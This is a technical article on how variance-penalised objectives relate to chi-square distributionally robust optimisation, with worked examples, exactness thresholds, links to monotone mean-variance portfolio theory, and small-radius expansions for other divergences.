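# Variance regularisation as a surrogate for distributionally robust learning

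## The two objectives and why anyone compares them

Variance regularisation and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) both train a statistical model to do more than keep its average error low on the data at hand. Variance regularisation minimises the average training loss plus a penalty that grows with how unevenly the losses fall across examples. DRO minimises the largest expected loss that any probability distribution close to the training data could produce. For one common definition of "close", the two objectives have the same value over a range of settings, and researchers have used each as a surrogate for the other.

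Both objectives start from a training sample of n examples, which the standard theory assumes are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. For each candidate model, a loss function assigns a number to every example, such as the squared error of the model's prediction. The learner wants to minimise the true expected loss over the unknown distribution, but can compute only the average loss over the sample. This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each training example. Choosing the model with the lowest sample average is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Operations researchers call it sample average approximation or empirical optimisation.

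ERM's weakness is that the model that performs best on a sample does so partly by luck. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists the names different fields give this effect, including the optimiser's curse and overfitting.

### Five losses

Suppose a model has losses of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 on five training examples. The average is 2. The deviations from it are −2, −1, −1, 0 and 4, and their squares add up to 22, so the loss variance is 22/5 = 4.4 and the standard deviation is about 2.10. (Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, divide by n − 1 and would get 5.5. In large samples the difference hardly matters.)

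Loss variance measures how much one fixed model's loss varies across examples. It differs from the variance of an estimator across repeated samples, but the two are linked. Over many samples of size n, the model's average loss would vary around its true expected loss with a standard deviation of roughly 2.10/√n. For n = 5 that is 0.94, so the average of 2 is a poor estimate of the expected loss. ERM prefers this model to one with a loss of 2.2 on every example because its average is lower, but a cautious person might choose the second model.

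Maurer and Pontil raise an obvious objection to that caution themselves. A high-variance average may overstate the true expected loss as easily as understate it, so why penalise a model for its variance? They base their answer on bounds for the excess risk, which is the expected loss of the chosen model minus the lowest achievable in the class. The advantage they find over ERM depends on certain conditions.

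ERM gives each example a weight of 0.2. If the weights are instead 0.16, 0.18, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.28, each has moved in proportion to how far its example's loss lies from the mean. The weights still sum to 1, but the first model's expected loss rises from 2 to 2.44. The rival's stays at 2.2 under any weights, so the rival now ranks first. Reweighting can raise a model's expected loss only to the extent that its losses differ from one another, which is why a worst case over weights is related to a penalty on spread.

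### The chi-square ball

A worst case needs a limit on how far the weights may stray from equality. Write pᵢ for the weight on example i and n·pᵢ for its relative weight, which equals 1 under ERM. A φ-divergence measures the distance by passing each relative weight through a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and averaging the results:

D(p) = (1/n) Σ φ(n·pᵢ)

Kullback–Leibler divergence uses φ(t) = t log t, total variation uses φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, and the Pearson chi-square divergence uses φ(t) = (t − 1)². The same definition works for any two distributions, with the ratio of their probabilities in place of n·pᵢ.

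The chi-square ball of radius η contains every set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 and satisfy

(1/n) Σ (n·pᵢ − 1)² ≤ η.

In the example the relative weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, and their mean squared deviation from 1 is 0.044. Other weightings with the same mean squared deviation raise the expected loss less. For instance, moving weight only from the example with loss 0 to the one with loss 6 raises it to 2.40 rather than 2.44. At η = 0 the ball contains only the equal weights, and the worst case is ERM's average loss. At η = n − 1, here 4, the ball includes the weighting that puts everything on one example, and the worst case is the largest single loss.

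All the weight stays on examples already in the sample, however large η is. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two imaginary adversaries. One reweights the observed examples within a budget, and the other moves the examples themselves and is penalised for the distance. The second corresponds to Wasserstein neighbourhoods, which can contain unobserved outcomes.

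### Each objective in two forms

For a model θ, let ℓᵢ(θ) be its loss on training example i, and let m(θ) and s(θ) be the mean and standard deviation of these losses. Each objective has two versions, and the learner chooses θ to minimise whichever version is used.

| | Penalty on spread | Worst case over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation; hard radius | m(θ) + √η · s(θ) | largest Σ pᵢℓᵢ(θ) over all p in the chi-square ball of radius η |
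| Variance; soft divergence cost | m(θ) + s(θ)² / (4λ) | largest value of Σ pᵢℓᵢ(θ) − λ · (1/n) Σ (n·pᵢ − 1)² over all p |

The second row replaces the limit on the divergence with a penalty of λ times the divergence. With η = 0.044, both entries in the first row are 2.44 for the five losses. With λ = 5, the worst-case weights are the same as before, so the expected loss is again 2.44. Subtracting the divergence penalty of 5 × 0.044 = 0.22 leaves 2.22, and the variance-penalised objective is also 2 + 4.4/20 = 2.22. The two columns agree as long as no worst-case weight has to be cut off at zero. The expected loss under the worst-case weights goes up by 0.44, while the soft objective goes up by half that.

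The hard radius in the first row allows the same amount of reweighting for every model, whereas under the soft penalty in the second row the amount depends on the model. At λ = 5, the worst-case weights have a mean squared deviation of 0.044 for a model with loss variance 4.4 and 0.004 for a model with variance 0.4. Restating losses in cents instead of dollars leaves the choice of model in the first row unchanged, but in the second row λ must also be multiplied by 100 to keep the choice the same.

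Published terminology often blurs this distinction. Kuhn and colleagues remark that people commonly call the scaled standard deviation a "variance regularizer", which they consider a slight abuse of language. Maurer and Pontil's "sample variance penalization" also penalises the standard deviation. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, use the soft worst case and so get a true variance term, although they maximise rewards, so their signs are reversed. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the hard and soft worst cases as separate problems.

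### Which one stands in for the other

Someone who wants protection against reweighting may still prefer the penalty because it replaces a maximisation over n weights with two summary statistics. Gotoh and colleagues describe the soft robust problem as almost the same as a mean–variance problem, and use this to study how to set the robustness parameter.

In the later *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) value the penalty more for its meaning than for its convenience. They define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises as the neighbourhood grows from zero, with its size suitably scaled. For smooth φ-divergences, that rate is the standard deviation, up to a constant. It can be used to compare the robustness of two decisions. The five-loss model's worst-case expected cost starts at 2 and rises by 2.10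 for each unit of √η, while its rival's stays at 2.2. The two costs are equal at η ≈ 0.009, and the rival is the better choice for any larger η.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, start instead from the penalised objective that Maurer and Pontil had proposed. That objective is generally non-convex even when the loss is convex, which can make it intractable to minimise. They therefore minimise the worst case over a chi-square ball, which is convex whenever the loss is. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) makes the same substitution for problems of choosing a limited set of items when each further item adds less than the one before.

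Any gap between the two objectives counts as an error in whichever one is used as a substitute for the other. That is the worst-case objective if the aim is to penalise the standard deviation, and the penalised objective if the aim is to protect against reweighting.

### Sampling error and real change

Robustness also serves two purposes, and the literature often runs them together. One is to correct for a finite sample: future data will come from the same distribution as the training data, and the only trouble is that n is limited. The other is to guard against a real change, where the model will face a different population from the one that supplied the sample. Blanchet and colleagues list these as separate cases, overfitting and distributional shift, and assign both to DRO. (They leave a further case, contaminated training data, to classical robust statistics.)

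The two purposes call for radii of very different sizes. A sample average misses the true expected loss by about s/√n, so a penalty of √η · s equals k standard errors when η = k²/n. A radius meant to cover sampling error should therefore shrink like 1/n. Suppose one group supplies 20% of 10,000 training examples and η = 6/n = 0.0006. Reweighting within the ball can raise that group's share to at most about 21%, an increase of about two and a half standard errors of the share.

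This works if the expected losses under the distributions in the ball span the right range, even if the ball does not contain the true distribution. With continuous data it cannot contain it, because its distributions put weight only on the observed examples. In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) choose the radius so that the minimised robust objective is an upper confidence bound on the lowest achievable expected loss, with the stated coverage in large samples.

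Now suppose the group's share in the new population will be 40%. Covering that change takes η = 0.25, about 400 times the earlier radius, and covering a population made up of the group alone takes η = 4. Neither figure depends on n, because collecting more data from the old population doesn't make the new one more similar to it. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) state in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the radius shrinks as ρ/n if the goal is good performance on the true distribution, and stays fixed at ρ if the goal is robustness to shifts.

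A fixed radius also changes the learner's target. With a shrinking radius, the learner approaches the same target as ERM as the sample grows, but with a fixed radius it aims for the model with the best worst-case performance, which may do worse on average. In their experiments, Duchi and Namkoong observed moderately worse average performance but better performance on the hard examples.

So a guarantee for one purpose does not carry over to the other. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing generalisation bounds need the radius to vanish as n grows, so DRO in effect protects against overfitting and not against shifts of any size. They analyse Wasserstein neighbourhoods and bound the excess loss in the new environment. One term of the bound falls as the neighbourhood gets closer to the new distribution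 and another rises with the radius, so a larger radius helps only while it lowers the first term by more than it raises the second.

### Converting published radii

Papers differ on whether the chi-square divergence includes a factor of one half and whether the stated radius has already been divided by n. Both versions of the divergence are still in use, and *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) omits the half. The conventions translate into η, the mean squared deviation of the relative weights from 1, as follows.

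| Source | φ(t) | Radius as written | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchi and Namkoong, on variance | ½(t − 1)² | ρ/n | 2ρ/n |
| Duchi and colleagues | smooth, with φ″(1) = 2 | ρ/n | ρ/n |
| Duchi and Namkoong, on uniform performance | ½(t − 1)² (chi-square case) | ρ | 2ρ |
| Levy and colleagues | ½(t − 1)² | ρ | 2ρ |
| Kuhn and colleagues | (t − 1)² | r | r |
| *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* | (t − 1)² | δ | δ |

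The conventions in the first two rows differ by a factor of two, even though the papers share two authors and a year. For a 95% two-sided interval, Duchi and colleagues would set ρ = 3.84, which gives η = 0.00384 at n = 1,000. Using that ρ with the first row's convention doubles η and makes the penalty 41% larger than intended. For a smooth φ other than the chi-square function, a radius δ corresponds to η ≈ 2δ/φ″(1) only when δ is small. Maurer and Pontil don't use a ball, but their penalty c√(V/n), where c is a constant and V is their sample variance, matches η = c²/(n − 1).

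Once the radius is on a single scale, we can use exact algebra to find when the two objectives are equal and expansions to find how far they differ for other neighbourhoods. We can also study how much computation each takes to minimise. These results don't establish that the chosen model will have a lower expected loss than ERM's. Finite-sample bounds describe what a learner can guarantee from n examples, large-sample comparisons show whether any gain over ERM lasts as n grows, and experiments test whether the gain appears on real data and with which choice of η.

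## Exact calculation for the chi-square ball

For a fixed model, finding the worst case over the chi-square ball means choosing the n weights that maximise the expected loss. In their work on variance-based regularisation, Duchi and Namkoong show in a few lines that this maximum is m + √η · s, provided the radius is not too large. The same argument gives the largest radius for which the formula holds.

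### The identity

As before, the model's losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ have mean m and standard deviation s. Write each weight as pᵢ = 1/n + uᵢ, where uᵢ is the deviation from ERM's equal weight. The weights sum to 1, so the deviations sum to 0. An example's relative weight differs from 1 by n·uᵢ, so the limit on the mean squared deviation becomes

Σ uᵢ² ≤ η/n.

The expected loss under the new weights is

Σ pᵢℓᵢ = m + Σ uᵢℓᵢ = m + Σ uᵢ(ℓᵢ − m).

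The last step subtracts m · Σ uᵢ, which is 0. This replaces each ℓᵢ with ℓᵢ − m, and the root mean square of these terms is the standard deviation s.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ aᵢbᵢ is at most √(Σ aᵢ²) · √(Σ bᵢ²) for any two lists of numbers. Here the first factor is at most √(η/n) and the second is √n · s. Every weighting in the ball therefore satisfies

Σ pᵢℓᵢ ≤ m + √η · s.

The two sides are equal only if the deviations uᵢ are a positive multiple of ℓᵢ − m and use up the whole radius. Exactly one set of weights does both:

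n·pᵢ = 1 + √η · (ℓᵢ − m)/s.

An example's relative weight is thus 1 plus √η times the number of standard deviations by which its loss exceeds the mean. For the losses 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 at η = 0.044, the relative weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, as in the earlier example.

### The exactness condition

So far the argument has ignored the requirement that no weight be negative. The formula gives its lowest weight to the example with the smallest loss, so only that example needs checking. Its relative weight is 1 − √η · (m − ℓ_min)/s, where ℓ_min is the smallest loss, and this is non-negative exactly when

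η ≤ s² / (m − ℓ_min)².

If the condition holds, the weights in the formula belong to the ball and the worst case equals m + √η · s. If it fails, the only weighting that could reach the Cauchy–Schwarz bound contains a negative entry, so every genuine weighting falls short and the worst case is strictly lower. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. (A model with the same loss on every example has s = 0, and both objectives equal m at any radius.)

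Duchi and Namkoong describe the condition as having "enough variance" in the losses, which is a fair summary if the variance is compared with the squared distance from the mean down to the smallest loss. The absolute size of the variance is irrelevant, since adding a constant to every loss, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the threshold. When the smallest loss is 0, the threshold is (s/m)², the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean.

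The threshold depends on how the losses are distributed. It is high when a model fits most examples well and a few badly. In the extreme case, where one example has loss 1 and the other n − 1 have loss 0, the threshold is n − 1, and at that radius the ball already contains every possible weighting. The threshold is low when a model fits most examples badly and a few well. In the extreme case, where one example has loss 0 and the others have loss 1, it is only 1/(n − 1).

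The threshold is at least 1/(n − 1) for every set of losses. Reducing any example's weight to zero requires a mean squared deviation of at least 1/(n − 1), which is attained by spreading that weight evenly over the other examples. In a smaller ball, all weights are positive, so none has to be cut off at zero. A penalty of one standard error, which corresponds to η = 1/n, is therefore exact for every model on every sample. A penalty of two standard errors, at η = 4/n, can fail to be exact for a model whose losses are sufficiently lopsided.

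For ordinary losses, the threshold is well inside these extremes. In large samples it is about 1/3 for losses spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, about 1 for exponentially distributed losses, and about 2 for squared errors with normal residuals. For a classifier with 0/1 losses and error rate q, it is (1 − q)/q, which is 9 at a 10% error rate. A radius meant to cover sampling error, such as 4/n, is far below all of these values when n = 1,000, at 0.004.

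A fixed radius meant to cover a real change in the population is more likely to exceed the threshold. In the earlier example, where a group made up 20% of the data, allowing for a population of that group alone required η = 4, which is above every threshold in the last paragraph except the classifier's. The threshold is even lower for losses that scatter symmetrically around their mean. Among 10,000 normally distributed losses, the smallest is typically about 3.85 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is about 0.07. Even the radius of 0.25, which allowed the group's share to double, would be too large for the formula.

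### The five losses beyond their threshold

The losses 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 have mean 2, variance 4.4 and smallest value 0, so their threshold is 4.4/4 = 1.1. At η = 0.25 the relative weights are about 0.52, 0.76, 0.76, 1.00 and 1.95, and both objectives equal 3.049. At η = 1.1 the first example's weight reaches zero. The relative weights are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 3, and both objectives equal 4.2.

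At η = 2 the formula would give the first example a relative weight of −0.35. The best a genuine weighting can do is to leave that example at zero and repeat the calculation on the rest. Suppose a fraction α of the examples keep positive weight, and let m_α and s_α be the mean and standard deviation of their losses. Spreading all the weight evenly over these examples uses up 1/α − 1 of the radius. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to what is left gives

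worst case = m_α + s_α · √(α(1 + η) − 1),

which reduces to the original formula when α = 1. The four remaining losses have mean 2.5 and variance 4.25, and α = 0.8, so the worst case is 2.5 + √(4.25 × 1.4) = 4.939. The formula for all five gives 4.966.

| η | m + √η · s | True worst case | Examples with positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.049 | 3.049 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 4.200 | 4.200 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.966 | 4.939 | 4 |
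| 3 | 5.633 | 5.549 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.195 | 6.000 | 1 |

At nearly twice the threshold, the gap is still under 1% of the objective. By η = 4, however, the formula gives 6.195, more than the largest of the five losses. No weighted average of the losses can exceed the largest one, so the penalised objective no longer equals the expected loss under any reweighting.

For 0/1 losses, the formula q + √(η·q(1 − q)) overestimates the worst-case error rate once the radius η exceeds (1 − q)/q. At that threshold, the worst-case weights fall entirely on the errors, so the worst-case error rate is 1. It stays at 1 for any larger radius, while the formula keeps increasing.

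### When a lower loss raises the objective

Because of the gap, minimising the penalised objective can select the worse of two models, which is perhaps more troubling than the size of the gap. Suppose one model has losses (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and another has losses (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The second does as well as the first on four examples and better on the fifth. It has mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4 and threshold 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. Its penalised objective is 0.8 + 0.4√η, which exceeds the first model's score of 1 as soon as η exceeds 0.25. At η = 1, the better model scores 1.2 and the worse one scores 1.

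This mistake can't occur with the worst case, because the weights are non-negative. Lowering one loss therefore can't raise any weighted average, so it can't raise the largest of them. At every radius of 0.25 or more, the second model's worst case is exactly 1, the same as the first model's.

The reversal begins exactly at the threshold because non-monotonicity and inexactness are the same condition. If one loss ℓᵢ increases slightly, m + √η · s changes at the rate

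(1/n) · [1 + √η · (ℓᵢ − m)/s].

This is the weight the identity assigns to example i. If it is negative, raising the example's loss would lower the penalised objective. For the five losses at η = 2, the first example's weight is about −0.07, and raising its loss from 0 to 0.1 lowers the objective by about 0.007. Following the gradient of the penalty at that point would push a learner towards doing worse on an example the model fits perfectly.

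### The soft penalty and monotone preferences

The soft version of the worst case, which charges λ times the divergence instead of imposing a limit, has its own exactness condition. In terms of the deviations uᵢ, the learner's imagined adversary maximises

m + Σ uᵢ(ℓᵢ − m) − λn · Σ uᵢ².

Each uᵢ now appears in a separate quadratic, and the maximum is at uᵢ = (ℓᵢ − m)/(2λn). These deviations sum to 0 without any further adjustment. Substituting them gives m + s²/(4λ), the variance-penalised objective, and the relative weights are 1 + (ℓᵢ − m)/(2λ). None is negative if and only if

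λ ≥ (m − ℓ_min)/2.

This condition no longer involves the variance. For the five losses, the threshold is λ = 1, where the relative weights are again 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 3, and both objectives equal 3.1. At λ = 0.5, the variance formula gives 4.2, but the true soft worst case is 4.05.

The soft condition is also easier to guarantee in advance. If every loss of every model lies in an interval of width M, then m − ℓ_min never exceeds M, and any λ of at least M/2 makes the two soft objectives identical for every model. With a hard radius, the only condition that gives a comparable guarantee is η ≤ 1/(n − 1).

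Below its threshold, the variance penalty can also favour higher losses, but comparison with a constant model shows this only at smaller λ. The model with losses (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) has a threshold of λ = 0.4, but the penalty ranks it behind (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) only when λ is below 0.2. Between those values, the penalty still favours some models with higher losses. At λ = 0.3, it scores (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) at 0.933 and (0.25, 1, 1, 1, 1) at 0.925, so it ranks the second model ahead even though that model's first loss is higher and its other losses are the same.

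Financial economists encountered this defect in a different setting. Harry Markowitz's classical mean–variance investor values a random payoff at its mean minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ measures aversion to risk. A payoff is a loss with the sign reversed, so this is the variance-penalised objective with λ = 1/(2γ). The exactness condition then requires that the best possible payoff be no more than 1/γ above the mean. If it is higher than that, raising it further would increase the variance penalty by more than the mean, and the investor would reject the increase even if it were free.

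In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009) regard mean–variance preferences as not economically meaningful wherever this happens. They propose a criterion that agrees with the classical one on its "domain of monotonicity", the set of payoffs where a better payoff never lowers the valuation, and differs from it elsewhere. Theirs is the monotone criterion that best approximates the original.

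Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2026), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean-variance preferences*, describe the same criterion by letting the investor throw money away. The investor may discard any non-negative amount Y, which can depend on the outcome, and the monotone value of a payoff W is the highest mean–variance value that W − Y can reach. Discarding money sometimes improves the classical value but never the monotone one, which already accounts for the best choice of Y.

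Translated back into losses, this construction gives exactly the worst case over non-negative weights. Let Y be any list of non-negative additions to the losses. Raising losses can't lower the worst case, and the worst case never exceeds the penalised objective, so

worst case of ℓ ≤ worst case of ℓ + Y ≤ penalised objective of ℓ + Y.

The smallest penalised objective over all choices of Y is therefore at least the worst case, and it equals the worst case because the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints pᵢ ≥ 0 give a list Y for which all three quantities are equal. The argument works for both a hard radius and a soft penalty on the divergence. For the five losses at η = 2, raising the first loss from 0 to about 0.758 lowers the standard-deviation objective from 4.966 to 4.939, which is the true worst case. So where the two objectives disagree, there is a good case for regarding the worst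 case as a correction of the penalty rather than a flawed approximation to it.

*On the computation of optimal monotone mean variance portfolios* (2012) connects the monotone criterion to a truncated quadratic utility, which makes optimal portfolios simpler to compute. A quadratic utility function rises with wealth up to a peak and then falls, while the truncated version stays flat after the peak. In the learning problem, the flat part corresponds to the examples with zero weight.

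The correction does not always change what the investor does. Trybuła and Zawisza (2019) found in *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* that the mean-variance and monotone mean-variance criteria have the same optimal solutions in a continuous-time market with a source of risk that no one can trade. Strub and Li later proved this for any market with continuous prices and no portfolio constraints, as Hu, Shi and Xu report in *Constrained Monotone Mean-Variance Problem*. The solutions agree because the investor's optimal final wealth stays inside the domain of monotonicity under both criteria.

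Agreement at the optimum is not guaranteed. Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean–Variance Portfolio Allocation*, characterises the markets in which an investor can set aside some cash and still improve the mean–variance trade-off of what remains. These are the markets where the classical optimum lies outside the domain of monotonicity. Černý and colleagues then derive the optimal strategies for the monotone criterion when asset returns are independent over time, without restricting their moments.

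These results are reassuring for portfolio choice but do not support the penalty in machine learning, because they depend on an investor who trades continuously in a market with continuous prices. A learner picks one model from a class and gets whatever losses that model has on the sample, and nothing in the training problem keeps the smallest loss close enough to the mean.

### Equal values and equal minimisers

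Everything above concerns one model at a time, but a learner compares many. The two objectives can be equal for some of those models and still have different minimisers.

Suppose there are only two models and η = 1. Model A has a loss of 1.1 on every example, and model B has losses (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The penalised objective is 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B, so A minimises it. The worst-case loss is 1.1 for A and 1 for B, so B minimises the robust objective. The two objectives are equal at A, the penalised minimiser, but their minimisers still differ because the penalised objective overestimates the worst-case loss at B. If the exactness condition holds at every model in the set, the two objectives are equal throughout the set and therefore have the same minimisers.

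Checking every model is often unnecessary, however, because the error always has the same sign. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound doesn't depend on the exactness condition, so the worst case is at most the penalised objective for every model. Write R(θ) for the worst case and P(θ) for the penalised objective, and suppose the condition holds at a model θ* that minimises R. Then for any other model θ,

P(θ*) = R(θ*) ≤ R(θ) ≤ P(θ),

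so θ* minimises P as well. Someone who wants the minimiser of the standard-deviation penalty can minimise the robust objective, compute s²/(m − ℓ_min)² at the solution, and compare it with η. If the radius passes that single check, the solution is a global minimiser of both objectives.

If θ* fails the check, the gap g = P(θ*) − R(θ*) still bounds how much is lost by minimising one objective instead of the other. The penalised objective at θ* is within g of its minimum, and the worst case at any minimiser of the penalised objective is within g of the lowest possible worst case. In the two-model example, g is 0.2 and A's worst case is 0.1 above B's.

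Checking the exactness condition at the penalty's minimiser is enough in one common case. Suppose the losses are continuous and convex in the parameters, the set of parameters is convex, and the condition holds strictly at that minimiser with s > 0. The penalised objective and the worst case then agree near the minimiser, so it is a local minimum of the worst case. Because the worst case is convex, the local minimum is also global. This argument does not apply to models A and B because choosing between two isolated models is not a convex problem.

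Duchi and Namkoong give a general limit on the gap. If the losses lie in an interval of width M, then

max(√η · s − Mη, 0) ≤ worst case − m ≤ √η · s.

In their notation Mη is 2Mρ/n. The proof uses the fact that m − ℓ_min is at most M, so the objectives are equal whenever s² ≥ ηM². If instead s² < ηM², the whole penalty √η · s is less than Mη, and the gap can't be larger than the penalty. The lower limit is therefore 0 whenever exactness is in doubt, so it gives little information about any particular sample. For the five losses at η = 2, it allows a gap as large as the whole penalty, 2.966, when the actual gap is 0.027.

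The bound is more useful for its rate. If ρ is held fixed as the sample grows, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, while the penalty for a model with a given loss variance shrinks only as 1/√n. The gap therefore becomes small even relative to the penalty when the radius is meant to cover sampling error. If η is fixed instead, the bound does not shrink.

### Guarantees before seeing the sample

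A learner who has the data can compute the threshold directly, but a general proof about the robust method must show, before the sample is drawn, that the condition will probably hold. Duchi and Namkoong's first theorem shows this for a single model whose losses have range M and true variance σ².

The proof needs only one new ingredient, which is that the sample variance of a bounded quantity is unlikely to come out far below the true variance. With high probability s² is at least 3σ²/64. Combining this with the sufficient condition s² ≥ ηM², exactness follows if

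n ≥ 44ρM²/σ², or equivalently η ≤ σ²/(22M²).

In the journal version, the condition printed in the theorem includes n ≥ 44M²/σ² without the factor ρ. The preprint also omits ρ, although both proofs use it. The omission is harmless for ρ ≤ 1 but not for larger values, such as ρ = 1.92, which corresponds to a conventional 95% interval in this notation.

Fair coin flips give a counterexample to the printed statement. Let the loss be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so M = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and take n = ρ = 176. The printed condition holds, since 44/0.25 = 176, so the theorem would imply that the formula is almost certainly exact. But the radius is η = 2ρ/n = 2, and when half the losses are 1 the formula gives 0.5 + √2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.21, which is above the largest possible loss. The formula is exact at this radius only if at most a third of the sampled losses are 1, which is extremely unlikely. With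 the factor restored, the theorem requires n ≥ 30,976 for this ρ.

The 2017 conference version includes the factor. Its main requirement is n ≥ 24ρM²/σ², or η ≤ σ²/(12M²), and it bounds the failure probability by exp(−nσ²/(36M²)). The journal version states a much smaller bound, exp(−3nσ²/(5M²)), but the lemma cited in its proof supports only about half that exponent. Neither slip affects the identity or the sample condition, which involve no probability.

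Even the corrected theorem is very conservative. For a classifier with a true error rate of 10%, the journal version's proof guarantees exactness up to η ≈ 0.004. If the sample error rate is also 10%, the actual threshold is 9. Most of the difference arises because the proof replaces m − ℓ_min, which is 0.1 here, with the full range of 1.

A guarantee for one model is not enough for a learner who picks the model after looking at the data. Duchi and Namkoong's second theorem therefore covers a whole class at once. It depends on the class's worst-case Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can match random noise. To compute it, attach a random sign to each example, find the largest absolute average of signed losses that any model in the class achieves, take the expectation over the signs, and then use the sample for which this is largest. Call the result 𝓡. For M ≤ n, the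 theorem asserts that with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−t) the identity holds simultaneously for every model whose true loss variance is at least

4ρM²/n + C · [𝓡² log³ n + (M²/n)(t + log log n)],

where C is a universal constant. The first term equals 2ηM², about what a single model would need, and the rest is the price of searching the class.

The required variance depends on the kind of model. For linear classifiers whose coefficient vector has bounded Euclidean length, it does not depend directly on the number of features. If the sum of the absolute coefficients is bounded instead, it grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For a general d-parameter model whose loss changes smoothly with the parameters, it grows in proportion to d. In all three cases it shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, when ρ is fixed.

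The theorem leaves C unspecified, so nobody can use it to check exactness on a given dataset. The conference version has explicit constants and requires a variance of at least τ², where τ² ≥ 32ρM²/n. However, its probability of failure is multiplied by a covering number, which is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within τ/32.

Both versions exclude models with low loss variance, even though a learner that penalises variance is looking for those models. The exclusion comes more from the method of proof than from a failure of the identity. A classifier that gets one of 10,000 examples wrong and a classifier that gets only one right both have a loss variance of about 0.0001, but the sample threshold is 9,999 for the first and about 0.0001 for the second.

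## Small-radius expansions for other neighbourhoods

The algebra for the chi-square ball is exact because its divergence is a sum of squares. Other smooth φ-divergences are close to a sum of squares only when the weights are nearly equal, so for them the equality is an approximation that improves as the radius shrinks. Some neighbourhoods are not quadratic even when the weights are nearly equal, and their penalties measure something other than variance.

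### Smooth divergences

Start with the soft worst case, which charges λ times the divergence. Gotoh and colleagues write δ for 1/λ, so δ = 0 is ERM and a larger δ means more robustness. If example i has relative weight 1 + tᵢ, where the tᵢ average to 0, the worst-case weights maximise

m + (1/n) Σ tᵢ(ℓᵢ − m) − (1/δ) · (1/n) Σ φ(1 + tᵢ).

Suppose φ is smooth near 1, with φ″(1) > 0 and φ′(1) = 0. (Subtracting a multiple of t − 1 from φ secures the last condition and leaves the divergence unchanged.) For small t, φ(1 + t) is then close to φ″(1)t²/2. With that replacement each tᵢ has its own quadratic, which peaks at tᵢ = δ(ℓᵢ − m)/φ″(1). Substituting these values gives

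soft worst case = m + δ/(2φ″(1)) · s² + smaller terms.

The chi-square function has φ″(1) = 2, which gives back m + s²/(4λ). For every other smooth φ, only the curvature at 1 matters at this order.

The next term comes from the cubic part of φ. Because the tᵢ were already optimal for the quadratic problem, it is enough to insert them into the part left out, and the result is

−φ‴(1)/(6φ″(1)³) · δ²μ₃,

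where μ₃ is the mean cubed deviation of the losses. Dividing μ₃ by s³ gives the skewness, which is positive when a few losses are far above the rest. The term after that, of order δ³, combines the fourth moment with the square of the variance, and Gotoh and colleagues call it a generalised kurtosis.

The skewness term can have either sign. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) derives the coefficients for the Cressie–Read family, divergences indexed by a number θ. In terms of losses, the coefficient on δ²μ₃ is (2 − θ)/6, which is zero at θ = 2, the chi-square case, and negative for larger θ. Two divergences with the same curvature can therefore give the same variance penalty, while the skewness term for a long upper tail raises the objective under one and lowers it under the other.

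*Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (2018), also by Gotoh, Kim and Lim, draws a practical conclusion from the leading term: a small amount of robustness always worsens the in-sample average, but it reduces the variance by an order of magnitude more. ERM minimises the average loss, so the slope of the average is zero there. Moving the parameters a distance proportional to δ therefore raises the average by order δ², whereas the variance generally has a nonzero slope at that point and falls by order δ.

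A hard radius r works in much the same way. For small r it matches a chi-square radius of η ≈ 2r/φ″(1), so

worst case ≈ m + √(2r/φ″(1)) · s,

and the relative weights are about 1 + √(2r/φ″(1)) · (ℓᵢ − m)/s. (Gotoh and colleagues' 2026 paper prints the weights without φ″(1), which is right only when φ″(1) = 1. Its formula for the worst-case cost is correct.)

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and exponential tilting

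For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence the soft worst case has a closed form, so we can compare the approximation with the exact answer. Each relative weight is proportional to exp(δℓᵢ), a reweighting known as exponential tilting, and

soft worst case = (1/δ) · log[(1/n) Σ exp(δℓᵢ)].

Every weight is positive at every δ, so none has to be cut off at zero. The variance penalty is still not exact in general, because expanding the logarithm gives m + δs²/2 + δ²μ₃/6 + …, and the terms after δs²/2 need not vanish. For example, the five losses 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 have s² = 4.4 and μ₃ = 10.8.

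| δ | Mean plus variance term | With skewness term added | Exact KL soft worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.220 | 2.238 | 2.238 |
| 0.3 | 2.660 | 2.822 | 2.797 |
| 1 | 4.200 | 6.000 | 4.424 |
| 2 | 6.400 | 13.600 | 5.195 |

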